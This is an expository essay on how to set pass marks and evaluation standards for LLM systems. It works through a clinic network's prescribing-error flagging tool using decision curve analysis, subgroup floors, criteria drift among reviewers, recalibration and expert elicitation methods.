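A hospital's risk model might cover five kinds of cyberattack and estimate an expected loss of $6 million a year. If the hospital's limit is $10 million, it cannot conclude from this estimate that it is below the limit, because the attacks left out of the model might add another $5 million. The model may still show that staff training would prevent more of the $6 million than new software would. That ranking could be wrong, though, if the software is most useful against attacks that nobody modelled. But two models can give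 very different totals and still rank the precautions in the same order, and Jackson and colleagues regard agreement on the ranking as a good sign.

Climate scientists already work this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some climate models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

The approach is harder to apply when the people who make something don't know how others will use it. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) raises this objection to Alisa Bokulich and Wendy Parker's view that scientists should judge models of data by their adequacy for particular purposes. Wallis's example comes from research on microbes, but an LLM supplier is in much the same position because it sells one model to both clinics and banks. The supplier's general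 test scores can't replace the operator's own standard.

The EU's AI Act doesn't set a number either. It will require high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" for their intended purpose, but Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate. They expect the technical standards now in preparation to concentrate on procedure. So the provider has to choose the accuracy measures, how to balance them, the test data and the pass mark. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors are acceptable.

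### Why evidence alone cannot set the pass mark

Some people would like to keep such judgements out of technical work altogether. The best-known argument that they can't is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave a short version:

1. Evidence never settles an empirical claim completely.
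2. Whoever accepts a claim therefore risks accepting a false one, and whoever rejects it risks rejecting a true one.
3. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad those errors would be.
4. How bad an error would be is a question of values.
5. So people who accept or reject claims have to make value judgements to do so.

In Rudner's factory examples, an inspector should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner's argument is about accepting and rejecting claims, which is part of scientific work itself. It therefore avoids the reply critics had made to earlier arguments, that values only influence which problems scientists study, before the real work begins.

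Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier steps, including how researchers classify their evidence. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists have examined the rat liver slides from that study at least three times, with different results. In the 1990 review, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify the growths and decided by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but may make dioxin look safer than it is. Regulators relied heavily on the 1978 study, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 review.

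The clinic network has the same problem with its records. Suppose 80 of the 500 serious errors are borderline, and version A misses 50 of those. If reviewers decide that the borderline cases are harmless, 420 serious errors remain, and version A finds 370 of them. Its sensitivity rises from 80% to 88%, although the system has not changed. Before reviewers start reading, the standard should therefore specify how they count borderline cases.

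For Douglas, values only help people decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. Wanting version A to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Values matter little when the chance of error is negligible or an error would affect nobody.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected to the assumption that scientists should accept or reject claims at all. Suppose an expert tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who might give it to children should demand more certainty that it is safe than a vet who might give it to pet monkeys. If the expert only declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey concluded that experts should report a probability and let each user weigh the consequences.

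Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that an expert who reports a probability of 2% has to accept that the evidence supports 2%, and that this could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept claims about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument had faults, but offers a new version based on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. For instance, an adviser who must describe a risk as "low" or "medium" has to decide which mistake would be worse.

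Much of Jeffrey's advice is still good design. If a system attaches a calibrated probability to each visit, a children's clinic can reopen records at 3% and an adult clinic at 8%. But this only moves the value judgement to whoever picks those thresholds, and the developers will have checked the probabilities against records that somebody had to label. Rudner's stronger claim, that even reporting a probability requires an ethical judgement, is still open to dispute. Even if he is wrong, anyone who uses a system acts on a claim that may be false and has to decide which error to risk. Jeffrey's vaccine example is also a good argument for setting a separate standard for each use. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, connect the two debates by suggesting that values enter an assessment through the goals it has to serve.

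### Putting a number on the value judgement

Vickers and Elkin proposed a practical way to do this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, because it shows how that patient weighs needless treatment against a missed disease. For the clinic network, *p* is the lowest probability of a serious error at which having a clinician review the visit is worthwhile.

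Let *M* be the harm avoided when a review catches a serious error, and *F* the cost of a needless review. Reviewing a visit is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is at least (1 − *p*) × *F*. At the lowest worthwhile probability the two sides are equal, so *F*/*M* = *p*/(1 − *p*). That ratio is the price of a false alarm, measured in correct flags, and it gives the formula for *n* visits:

Net benefit = (correct flags / *n*) − (false alarms / *n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

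Few people can name their *p* when asked directly. It is easier for them to say how many records they would reread to find one serious error. Someone who answers "twenty" accepts 19 false alarms for each error found, so *p* is 1 in 20, or 5%. At that value, version A scores 0.04 − 0.08/19, or about 0.0358, and version B scores 0.035 − 0.035/19, or about 0.0332. Over 10,000 visits, version A is worth as much as a system that finds 358 serious errors with no false alarms, and version B as much as one that finds 332.

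The choice between them depends on the 500 extra flags that version A raises, of which 50 are correct and 450 are false alarms. Version A is better only if one missed case is worse than nine false alarms, which means a *p* below 10%. The accuracy figures in the first table don't show this because they don't include the harm of an error.

Reasonable people will give different answers. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate. A common threshold is 10%, but clinicians from different countries gave values from 5% to 40%. A threshold of 5% means accepting 19 unnecessary major operations for each necessary one, while 40% means accepting only one and a half. *Net benefit approaches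 to the evaluation of prediction models* therefore recommends plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable values. If everyone on the clinic network's panel gives a *p* between 3% and 8%, version A has the higher net benefit across that range, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure. If their answers run from 5% to 20%, they have a disagreement to resolve.

The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but staff who see 800 a month may start ignoring flags, including the correct ones. It also treats all serious errors as equally harmful. The counts come from a sample, so they are uncertain, which matters when two versions have similar results. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) warns against replacing other measures with this analysis, and Van Calster and colleagues want developers to report calibration alongside it.

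The formula also works only where someone can count correct flags. For a drafted hazard assessment, experts could instead list in advance the hazards that any competent draft must include, and fail a draft that omits any of them.

### Compared with what?

Suppose that without the LLM, clinicians pick out 500 worrying visits a month, reread the notes and find 200 serious errors. The next table compares these spot checks with both versions and with rereading every visit. It gives net benefit in correct flags per 10,000 visits and assumes that clinicians recognise every error in the records they reread. Rereading nothing would score zero in every row.

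| Lowest worthwhile probability (*p*) | False alarms accepted per error found | Spot checks | Version A | Version B | Every visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 | 197 | 392 | 346 | 404 |
| 5% | 19 | 184 | 358 | 332 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 167 | 311 | 311 | −556 |
| 20% | 4 | 125 | 200 | 263 | −1,875 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0 | −133 | 117 | −5,833 |

A perfect version would score 500 in every row. If the network made that its pass mark, both versions would fail and patients would be left with the spot checks, which are worse at most values of *p*. The perfect score is more useful for showing how much room for improvement is left. At a *p* of 5%, version A achieves 72% of what is possible.

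Current human practice is usually the fairest benchmark, since it is what patients will get if the network rejects the system. Both versions beat the clinicians' spot checks in every row down to 20%, but at 40% version A does worse than the spot checks. The network has to measure current practice rather than assume it is good, since Amsterdam's caseworkers turned out to be biased too. Staff and system are also worth testing together, because if clinicians drop their spot checks when the LLM arrives, the network will miss any errors that only the clinicians would have found.

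Having no assessment can mean acting on nobody or acting on everybody, and acting on everybody can be better than using an assessment. In a medical example from *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, doctors were taking biopsies from all men with a raised result on a common blood test for prostate cancer, and 25% of these men had high-grade cancer. A new marker would have spared a third of the men who had unnecessary biopsies, but would have found only 22 of every 25 high-grade cancers. If finding a cancer is nine times as important as avoiding an unnecessary biopsy, biopsy for everyone has a net benefit of 16.7%, slightly higher than the marker's 16.4%.

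In the clinic network, one in 88 of the visits that version A does not flag contains a serious error. Rereading every visit is therefore better than using version A only if one missed case is worse than 87 needless rereadings. If *p* is above one third, version A is worse than rereading nothing. A system that is worse than rereading nothing should not be in use, and being better than that is only a weak reason to use it when a working alternative exists.

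### Minimum results for particular groups

Net benefit adds all patients together, so gains for adults can offset losses for children. Suppose children account for 60 of the 500 serious errors. Version A finds 370 of the 440 errors in adults' visits (84%) but only 30 of the 60 in children's (50%), a gap that the overall figure of 80% doesn't show.

The network can guard against it with a floor, a minimum result for a named group, such as finding at least 70% of serious errors in children's visits. However, Van Calster and colleagues argue that demanding a fixed sensitivity, though it sounds reasonable, has no basis in decision theory because it ignores how many false alarms the demand will cause. For example, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests a target of at least 95% recall, another name for sensitivity, in high-risk fields such as medical advice. A system that flagged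 95% of visits at random would be expected to reach that target and would be useless. The paper does advise developers to treat such numbers as starting points and adjust them to the harm that failures cause.

The objection is right that sensitivity should not be the only test of a system. But a floor is meant to prevent one group from being made worse off for another's benefit, and it does this well enough if the standard also limits false alarms. The group should name the protected groups before testing, with help from the people affected, so that it doesn't overlook one as Amsterdam overlooked parents. Results for small groups are also uncertain, and 60 errors are not many. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the AI Act's documentation rules cover accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall, but here too the Act sets no figure.

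According to *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026), a standard for an LLM system often combines test data, a rubric, a grader, a tolerance and a statistical decision rule. The clinic network's could be quite short:

> The system will choose which visits a clinician rereads the next day. We will test it on 10,000 visits that its developers have not seen. Two clinicians will label each record without knowing what the system flagged, and borderline errors will count as serious. With *p* at 5%, the system must have a higher net benefit than our spot checks. It must find at least 70% of serious errors in children's visits and raise no more than 1,300 flags in total.

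Version A passes every condition except the one on children.

### When to stop revising

Developers can nearly always improve something, so the standard also needs a rule for when to stop. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) proposes retraining a model until its agreement with people is high enough and its measured uncertainty is low enough. That rule is easy to automate, but it could delay a useful system for an improvement that would make no difference to anyone. It could also allow the release of a system that repeats its reviewers' mistakes with low measured uncertainty.

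*What is an Adequate Model?* (Weil, 1983) contrasts fixed statistical standards for models with the value of information, an idea from decision theory. Information has practical value only if it could change what somebody does, so a better rule is for the group to stop when another round is unlikely to change its decision, or when the likely gain does not justify the extra work and delay.

Suppose version A had met the floor for children. At a *p* of 5%, replacing the spot checks with version A would gain the equivalent of 174 correct flags a month. The developers ask for two more months, and they see a one-in-four chance of finding a version worth another 20 a month. The expected gain is 5 a month, but the delay would lose 348, which would take almost six years to make up. The network should therefore release version A and keep improving it in use.

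Since version A fails the floor, the network can't release it for everyone, and the developers need to estimate their chance of fixing the problem with children. If the cause is a missing weight in the notes, one more round may well be enough. If they have tried three times and don't know the cause, the network can give up, or it can limit version A to adults and keep the spot checks for children, after testing the adult-only system against its own standard. Amsterdam's team wanted about another year for Smart Check, and this rule would have required them to explain what result they expected from that year and how likely it was to change the city's decision.

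These estimates are easily biased. Developers who enjoy the work will expect another round to help, while managers who have announced a launch date will expect it to achieve nothing. Both should write down their estimates before each round and compare them afterwards with the results. If three rounds in a row have delivered only a fifth of the estimated improvement, the group has good reason to discount the estimate for the next round.

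## Turning expert corrections into changes to the system

Version A finds only 30 of the 60 serious errors in children's visits. The network requires 70%, so the developers have to get it to find at least 12 more. Clinicians can give them a list of the 30 missed errors, but the developers can't tell from the list whether to rewrite the prompt, switch to a better model or put scales in every consulting room.

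### Reviewing a case

Clinicians should read the visit notes and write down their own verdict before they open the LLM's answer, since people who see an answer first tend to move towards it (a later section returns to this). Then they compare the two and fill in a correction record. For one of the missed visits, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Versions | System version A; second edition of the definition of "serious error" |
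| Verdict before seeing the output | Serious error |
| System's output | No flag |
| Type of error | Missed case |
| Severity | Could cause lasting harm |
| Evidence | Age (three) in line 2, dose in line 9, no weight anywhere |
| Reason | The dose is normal for an adult but above the guideline's limit for a small child |
| Second reviewer | Agrees |

Developers can use severity to decide which errors to fix first. The evidence field shows what information the system had, which here was an age but no weight. The reason gives the rule in words that a developer can put into a prompt. Clinicians should also fill in records for false alarms and for a few correct flags, because a system that flags the right visit for the wrong reason may miss the next visit that should be flagged.

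Asking experts for a line number takes longer than giving them a box for free comments, but people fill in such boxes badly. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people who graded chatbots' answers, found that their explanations were often superficial and sometimes contradicted their scores. The graders also confused criteria, such as correctness with depth, and seemed to score by an overall feeling. Having to give a line number makes it harder to rely on such a feeling.

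A second clinician should review some of the records independently. When the two disagree, a third can check whether both saw the same facts. If one of them overlooked the child's age, correcting that resolves the disagreement. If they read the guideline differently, a senior clinician can decide and add the ruling to the written definition. But sometimes good clinicians still disagree about how dangerous a prescription is. A majority vote, like the one the seven pathologists took on the dioxin slides, would then give the developers a single label and hide the disagreement from them.

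In such cases the network can keep both verdicts and calculate its results both ways. Suppose clinicians dispute 6 of the 60 errors in children's visits, and version A flagged one of those 6. Version A then finds 30 of 60 errors (50%) with the disputed ones included and 29 of 54 (54%) without them. Borderline errors count under the standard, so the official figure is 50%. Version A fails either way, so work can start before the six cases are settled.

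### Criteria drift

Reviewers also come to disagree with their own earlier verdicts. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine practitioners were observed using EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for an LLM's output. The LLM had to list the names in tweets. Participants marked its lists as good or bad, and EvalGen searched for checks that matched their marks.

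Marking the lists changed what the participants wanted. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, at first rejected any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to accept lists in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift. They describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to discover their criteria.

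The study was small and the task was harmless, but the researchers doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the LLM produced. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays.

Later work partly supports this. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 people who use LLM graders at work, who also discovered their criteria as they went along. The researchers then built Attune, a scoring tool in which an LLM compares records in pairs and the software turns its stated reasons into a draft list of criteria. Eight domain experts tried Attune, and most checked this list once and rarely went back to it. A good first list may reduce drift, but the experts had only 35 to 40 minutes. Some also felt reassured that the list was complete when a criterion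 they had added matched no record, although this doesn't show whether the list lacked criteria that nobody had thought of. One expert, an emergency surgeon, found a gap that the clinic network would recognise. The list included blood loss but not age, although losing blood is more dangerous for a child.

Reviewers' criteria can drift because they have learned something or because they have lowered their standards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) discusses how far changed criteria are improvements rather than a fit to the outputs people happened to see. It describes such fitting as more of a concern with domain experts, who set their criteria from professional knowledge, than with lay users, who may need to see outputs before they know what they want. The surgeon's addition came from medicine and would apply to any triage system. Changing "all" to "most" because the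 LLM often fails to manage "all" is more suspect. Before accepting a change, the clinic network could ask its reviewers whether they would make it if a junior doctor had written the answers.

Once the group accepts a change, it has to regrade earlier cases so that the results don't mix two definitions. Suppose that in January version A finds 400 of 500 serious errors. In February the clinicians decide that prescribing certain drugs to a child without recording a weight is also a serious error. This adds 40 errors a month, of which version A finds 10, so its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 76% (410 of 540) although the system has not changed. If clinicians regrade January's records, they get 76% for January too, and the apparent decline disappears. They only need to reopen the records that the new definition could affect, in this case the children's prescriptions. The correction record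 therefore includes the edition of the definition.

The same confusion can arise when an LLM does some of the grading. *Who Drifted* (2026), which tries to separate changes in a system from changes in its grader, deliberately altered an LLM grader. One condition replaced it with a smaller model, and another told it to choose the lower score whenever two adjacent scores both seemed to fit. An operator can detect such a change by keeping a batch of old outputs and having the grader rescore them from time to time, since a drop in the scores of identical outputs means the grader has changed.

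### Finding the cause

Once they have the corrected records, the developers can rerun the system on the 30 missed visits, changing one thing at a time. They need several runs per visit, because an LLM may give different answers to the same input. In the forestry study, Gültekin and colleagues ran each prompt five times and used the most representative response. That suits a demonstration, but when developers are diagnosing errors, it would hide how often the system's answers conflict.

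The developers can first give two clinicians the question exactly as the prompt words it. If the clinicians answer differently, the question is unclear. Next, the developers can type the child's weight into the notes by hand. If the system now flags the visit, it lacked evidence, and somebody has to find out whether the weight was in a file the LLM never received or was never written down. If the LLM already had all the facts, a pharmacist can apply the system's written dose rule by hand. If this gives the same wrong answer, the rule is at fault.

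If the system ranks risky visits above safe ones but its probabilities are too high or too low, it is poorly calibrated. If the question, facts and rule are all sound and the answer is still wrong, the developers can try the same input on a stronger model. They should also check that the surrounding software passes on every flag.

Adding the missing weight and checking whether the answer changes gives better evidence of why the LLM made the mistake than asking it does. Chopra and colleagues warn that the reasons an LLM gives are rationalisations after the fact, and that the true cause of its judgement remains difficult to find.

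The network's developers might find the following:

| Cause | Missed visits |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody recorded the child's weight | 16 |
| The weight was on file but did not reach the LLM | 5 |
| The system used an outdated dose table | 4 |
| The model was wrong despite having everything it needed | 3 |
| The question was unclear | 2 |

A developer who saw only the 30 misses would probably have started by rewriting the prompt, which might fix two of them. The biggest cause is a shortage of scales, which affected 16 of the missed visits and which only the operator can address. Without more scales, the developers would have to recover 12 of the other 14 misses to reach the 70% floor. If nurses record every weight and the system then catches 12 of the 16 visits, version A reaches 42 out of 60 and meets the floor.

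### Choosing the change

The table below matches each cause with a change. The costs are only a rough guide.

| Cause | Change | Feedback it needs | Cost | Possible side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear question | Reword the prompt | A ruling on what the question means | Hours | Answers to other cases change too |
| Missing evidence | Add retrieval, or pass on more of the record | Which document or field holds the fact | Days, then upkeep of the documents | Irrelevant or outdated passages distract the LLM |
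| Wrong rule | Correct the rule and add examples | The right rule, with cases on both sides of it | Hours or days of expert time | The LLM copies accidental features of the examples |
| Poor calibration | Recalibrate | Verdicts or outcomes for hundreds of scored cases | Little computing, much reviewing | Scores get worse for some groups |
| Weak base model | Switch to another model | A full set of test cases | Days or weeks of retesting | New errors where the old model was right |
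| Weak base model, with no suitable replacement | Fine-tune | Many reliable examples of correct answers | Weeks, and again for each new base model | The model gets worse at other tasks |
| Fault in the workflow | Change forms, software or staffing | Accounts from the people who do the work | From almost nothing to new equipment | More work for staff, who may enter guesses |

Rewording a criterion is easy, but it doesn't reliably change an LLM's judgments. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 health conversations in which an LLM had judged a reply against a criterion. Researchers reversed the criterion's meaning, which should have reversed the verdict every time. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for replies from one model and 32.2% for replies from another. A separate LLM wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that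 is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A smaller change, such as a subtler definition of "serious", may also have no effect.

Rewording can also change too much. In Chopra and colleagues' study of 12 practitioners, one wanted a "localized" effect but found that "the LLM re-scored everything", while another expected a broad effect but changed very few scores. After each rewording, developers should rerun all the reviewed cases and list every answer that changed, including answers that used to be right.

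A more consistent system is not necessarily more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an LLM clarified grading instructions without seeing any human verdicts. LLM judges who used the clarified instructions agreed more with each other but no more with people. Developers still need the clinicians' verdicts to find out whether a clearer prompt improves the answers.

Chopra and colleagues also compared different kinds of feedback. They used 86 simulated patient records from a mass-casualty exercise, which clinicians had scored for severity from 1 to 4, and 500 school essays with scores from 1 to 6. They tested Attune against a system that had only a prompt, which an optimisation program rewrote in response to the feedback. The table shows how often each system gave exactly the same score as the experts.

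| Feedback | Triage, prompt | Triage, Attune | Essays, prompt | Essays, Attune |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
| One example per score | 46% | 63% | 31% | 43% |
| How many records should get each score | 44% | 58% | 46% | 61% |
| Written rules | 78% | 86% | 41% | 58% |

Written rules helped far more than examples in triage, probably because clinicians themselves follow a protocol there. For essays, where quality is harder to put into rules, the correct distribution of scores helped most. Prescribing by weight is more like triage, so the clinic network should start with its dosing rules. However, there was only one example per score, and more might have narrowed the gap between examples and rules. A real operator also wouldn't know the correct distribution of scores. Some of the experts who tried Attune objected to imposing any distribution in medicine, because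 the number of badly injured patients can't be set in advance.

Attune handles corrections in an unusual way. The LLM first judges many pairs of records, for example that patient A is more severely injured than patient B. These verdicts can contradict each other, so the software looks for the scores that minimise

Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if the scores contradict verdict *i* and 0 if they don't. The weight *w*ᵢ is twice as large for a tie as for a win. An expert's correction enters as a condition that the scores must satisfy, such as "this patient gets a 3". The corrected patient is then certain to get a 3, and similar patients may move too because the LLM has compared them with that one. No rewording offers such a guarantee. On the other hand, an expert's mistake becomes just as binding.

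Fine-tuning needs more expert material than many teams can collect. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks spent with a university team of three developers building a chatbot to advise teaching staff. The team wanted to record real consultations but dropped the idea because it would have damaged trust. It staged four conversations, but these were too few and needed a lot of cleaning. Then it built a simulated teacher that asked for advice, and paid 18 experts to answer. This produced more than 130 dialogues, still too few for fine-tuning, so the developers generated 1,000 artificial ones in the same style. They had no time to check these before training and looked only at the trained model's output.

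The same team also struggled to get experts' judgements of the output. It held three workshops, each with two experts, to improve the criteria that an LLM judge would apply. Some participants lost track of whether they were evaluating the chatbot or the criteria. They couldn't see how an edit changed the judge's scores, so they made only minor edits. The team also asked experts to rate whole conversations, but this was so tedious that the developers took over, believing they now had a reasonable sense of what the experts would say.

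This evidence comes from one team whose chatbot did not assess risk, but busy clinicians would probably react similarly. The network could save their time for difficult cases and rulings on definitions, and show them immediately what each edit does. When most answers got a perfect score on a criterion, the team's developers suspected that it wasn't important, because it didn't help them tell two models apart. The network should not copy this habit, because it needs some criteria, such as a check for lethal doses, that should produce perfect scores nearly every month.

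### Recalibrating probabilities

Suppose version A also gives each visit a probability of containing a serious error. Clinicians review 400 visits given a probability of 20% and find serious errors in 20 of them, or 5%. These probabilities are too high, and the developers can correct them without changing the LLM.

In the usual method, the developers add the same shift to the log-odds of every score. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 20% has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. The observed 5% has odds of 1/19 and log-odds of −2.94, so the shift is about −1.56. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, which become −1.56, a probability of about 17%.

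This assumes that one shift fits all scores, which is reasonable if the system weighs the evidence in each visit correctly but uses the wrong base rate for errors. By Bayes' rule, a wrong base rate multiplies the estimated odds of an error in every visit by the same factor, which adds a constant to the log-odds. The base rate might be wrong if the developers had tuned the system on a collection in which errors were much more common than in the clinics.

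To test the assumption, clinicians should also review visits with other scores. Suppose 40% of those with a score of 50% contain an error, not 17%. The developers could then fit a straight line instead of a single shift:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

The two results give *a* = −0.41 and *b* = 1.83. The choice between the single shift and the line matters a great deal at the top of the scale, where the shift changes a score of 80% to 46% and the line changes it to 89%. A line can fit any two points perfectly, so the developers would need results at other scores to know whether this one is accurate.

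The sample size also limits how precise the correction can be. With 20 errors in 400 visits, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 8%, so the corrected value for a score of 50% could be between about 12% and 25%. If clinicians had reviewed only 40 visits and found two errors, the developers would know very little about the true rate.

Recalibration with a single shift leaves the order of the visits unchanged, so it can't help the system detect a child's dose that it missed. If the network keeps its old threshold, though, fewer visits get flagged. With a threshold of 10%, a visit now needs an original score of about 35% to be flagged. A single shift can also make the scores worse for one group. If the scores are too high for adults but too low for children, a shift based mostly on adults will push the children's scores even lower. The network should check the two groups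 separately before it applies the shift to both.

### Whether corrections carry over to new cases

An expert can correct an answer without improving the system that produced it. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, had ChatGPT assess four industrial machines under ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing the risks of machinery. For each hazard, ChatGPT had to suggest a required performance level, which rates how reliable a safety function such as an automatic stop needs to be, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The rating depends on how severe an injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. The correct ratings came from a published German report. Safety experts compared ChatGPT's answers with the report, sent a second prompt, and were to continue until the answers matched the report.

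Iyenghar reports that average accuracy rose from 85% to 100%, although the initial figures for the four machines (50%, 75%, 100% and 100%) average 81%. The final 100% doesn't show whether the system learned anything, because people corrected its answers until they matched the key. The ratings before and after the second prompt are more informative.

| Machine and hazard or function | Correct rating | First answer | After second prompt |
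| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorised gate, crushing | c | d | c |
| Weaving machine, crushing | d | d | d |
| Transport vehicle, collision with a worker | d | d | c |
| Printing press, speed limit with the guard open | d | d | c |

The second prompt asked ChatGPT to reassess the risks with safety measures in place. This corrected one rating but made two correct ratings too low, which is the dangerous direction, because ChatGPT gave the measures too much credit. The experts restored the correct ratings, but the same prompt could still cause the same error on the next vehicle. A clinic network that worked this way would have accurate records for this month's children but repeat the same errors next month.

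The first prompts also gave away part of the answer. The gate prompt instructed ChatGPT to focus on crushing and shearing and mentioned pressure-sensitive edges, the protective device in the answer key. The printing press prompt described all three safety functions. Clever Hans, the horse in the title, seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people who knew the answer. Iyenghar uses the story as a warning about LLMs, but the experiment comes close to making the same mistake. A better test would have been to run the revised prompts unchanged on a fifth machine, as a held-out case of the kind discussed in a later section. The study still suggests that ChatGPT can save roughly 30–60% of the time, though the panel that rated its output included the author's colleagues at a safety consultancy.

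Gültekin and colleagues refined their forestry tool in two cycles, without an answer key. Three experts first explained what they needed the tool to do, such as consider the machines' surroundings, follow a recognised standard and show its reasoning. In response, the researchers added retrieval, chose a cybersecurity standard for industrial control systems, and wrote prompts to curb the LLM's overconfidence. Then 12 experts, including the original three, each tried the tool for 10 to 15 minutes and judged a complete assessment it had generated.

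None of the 12 experts found the assessment trustworthy. Eight thought parts of it were inaccurate, and nine said it lacked information they would expect, such as a system description. The risk figures seemed arbitrary. But ten said they would use the tool to support their work, and nine liked the idea of using it to criticise assessments written by people. These views are compatible, because an expert can ignore a bad suggestion in the tool's review but has to find every error in a finished document it produces.

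The study can't show how much the first round of feedback improved the tool, since the 12 experts didn't rate the earlier version. It also doesn't establish which of several possible causes explains the failures. The base model, Llama 2 7B, is a small model from 2023 and far weaker than current ones. The retrieved documents were often too general, partly because forestry has no cybersecurity standard of its own. The tool also had to write the whole assessment at once. Running the same task on a stronger model would have been an easy way to separate the effect of the base model from the other two.

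The researchers recommend a different workflow, in which an expert approves each stage before the next begins. SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a similar workflow in the Hazard Identification Tool, an LLM-based assistant for safety engineers. An LLM first turns a short account of a machine into a system description and requirements. It proposes hazards only after people have reviewed these, with help from retrieved safety documents. In one limited manufacturing case, the tool produced better hazards than an off-the-shelf LLM and took less expert effort than the usual workshops, but its list was less complete than one by experts alone. The abstract gives no figures, so we can't tell whether the saved effort justified the missing hazards, especially since a single serious omission could outweigh many saved hours.

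RiskRAG, a tool that drafts risk reports about AI models, shows how feedback can help when the main problem is presentation. Developers normally describe a model's risks in a short document called a model card. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found that only 14% of about 461,000 model cards had a section on risks, and that 96% of those sections were copies. They showed a draft report to 16 AI developers in five rounds, with three or four new people in each. Each developer decided whether to use a certain model in a chatbot that filters job applicants, and said what would have made the decision easier. The researchers revised the report after each round and stopped when no significant new problems came up.

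Participants asked for risks ranked by importance, tied to concrete uses and listed with ways to reduce them. RiskRAG retrieves passages from the model cards of similar models and from a database of AI incidents, and GPT-4o rewrites them in a standard form. The researchers then tested the resulting reports on other people, which Iyenghar's study did not do. Of 50 developers, 74% preferred the new report to an ordinary model card for their task. In another study of 115 developers, designers and media professionals, people using the reports gave better reasons for choosing a model and chose more cautiously.

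These results are encouraging for the format, but people can prefer a report that leaves out an important risk, particularly if it is well organised. All 16 people who shaped the format were also AI developers. They had no new complaints after five rounds, but a rejected job applicant might have had some.

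## Estimating probabilities with human and simulated expert panels

Clinicians can correct a missed flag because the visit notes show what the system should have found. But the records don't contain answers to some of the clinic network's other questions, such as how many children out of 1,000 would need hospital treatment after an adult dose of a certain drug. The network has seen only a handful of such cases, so it has to ask people who know the drug. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' estimates, and researchers have begun to use LLMs as the experts.

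### Delphi and IDEA

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing, and each separately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator then circulates a summary of the estimates and arguments without names, so that junior experts can contradict senior ones. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

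The method is slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months. A risk assessment of five US nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years.

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant in which the experts also talk to each other. In the first step, as Murray and colleagues describe it in their methodology paper, each expert studies the briefing alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the truth. A clinician might answer 10, 80, 30 and 70%. The questions about the extremes come first to guard against overconfidence, since people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

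Suppose four clinicians give best guesses of 20, 30, 40 and 200 children. The facilitator calls a meeting, where they discover that the fourth clinician was thinking of a week's treatment and the others of a single dose. The estimate in the network is for a single dose. In the second round they answer 20, 30, 40 and 60. IDEA doesn't require agreement, so the fourth can stay at 60 if she has reasons.

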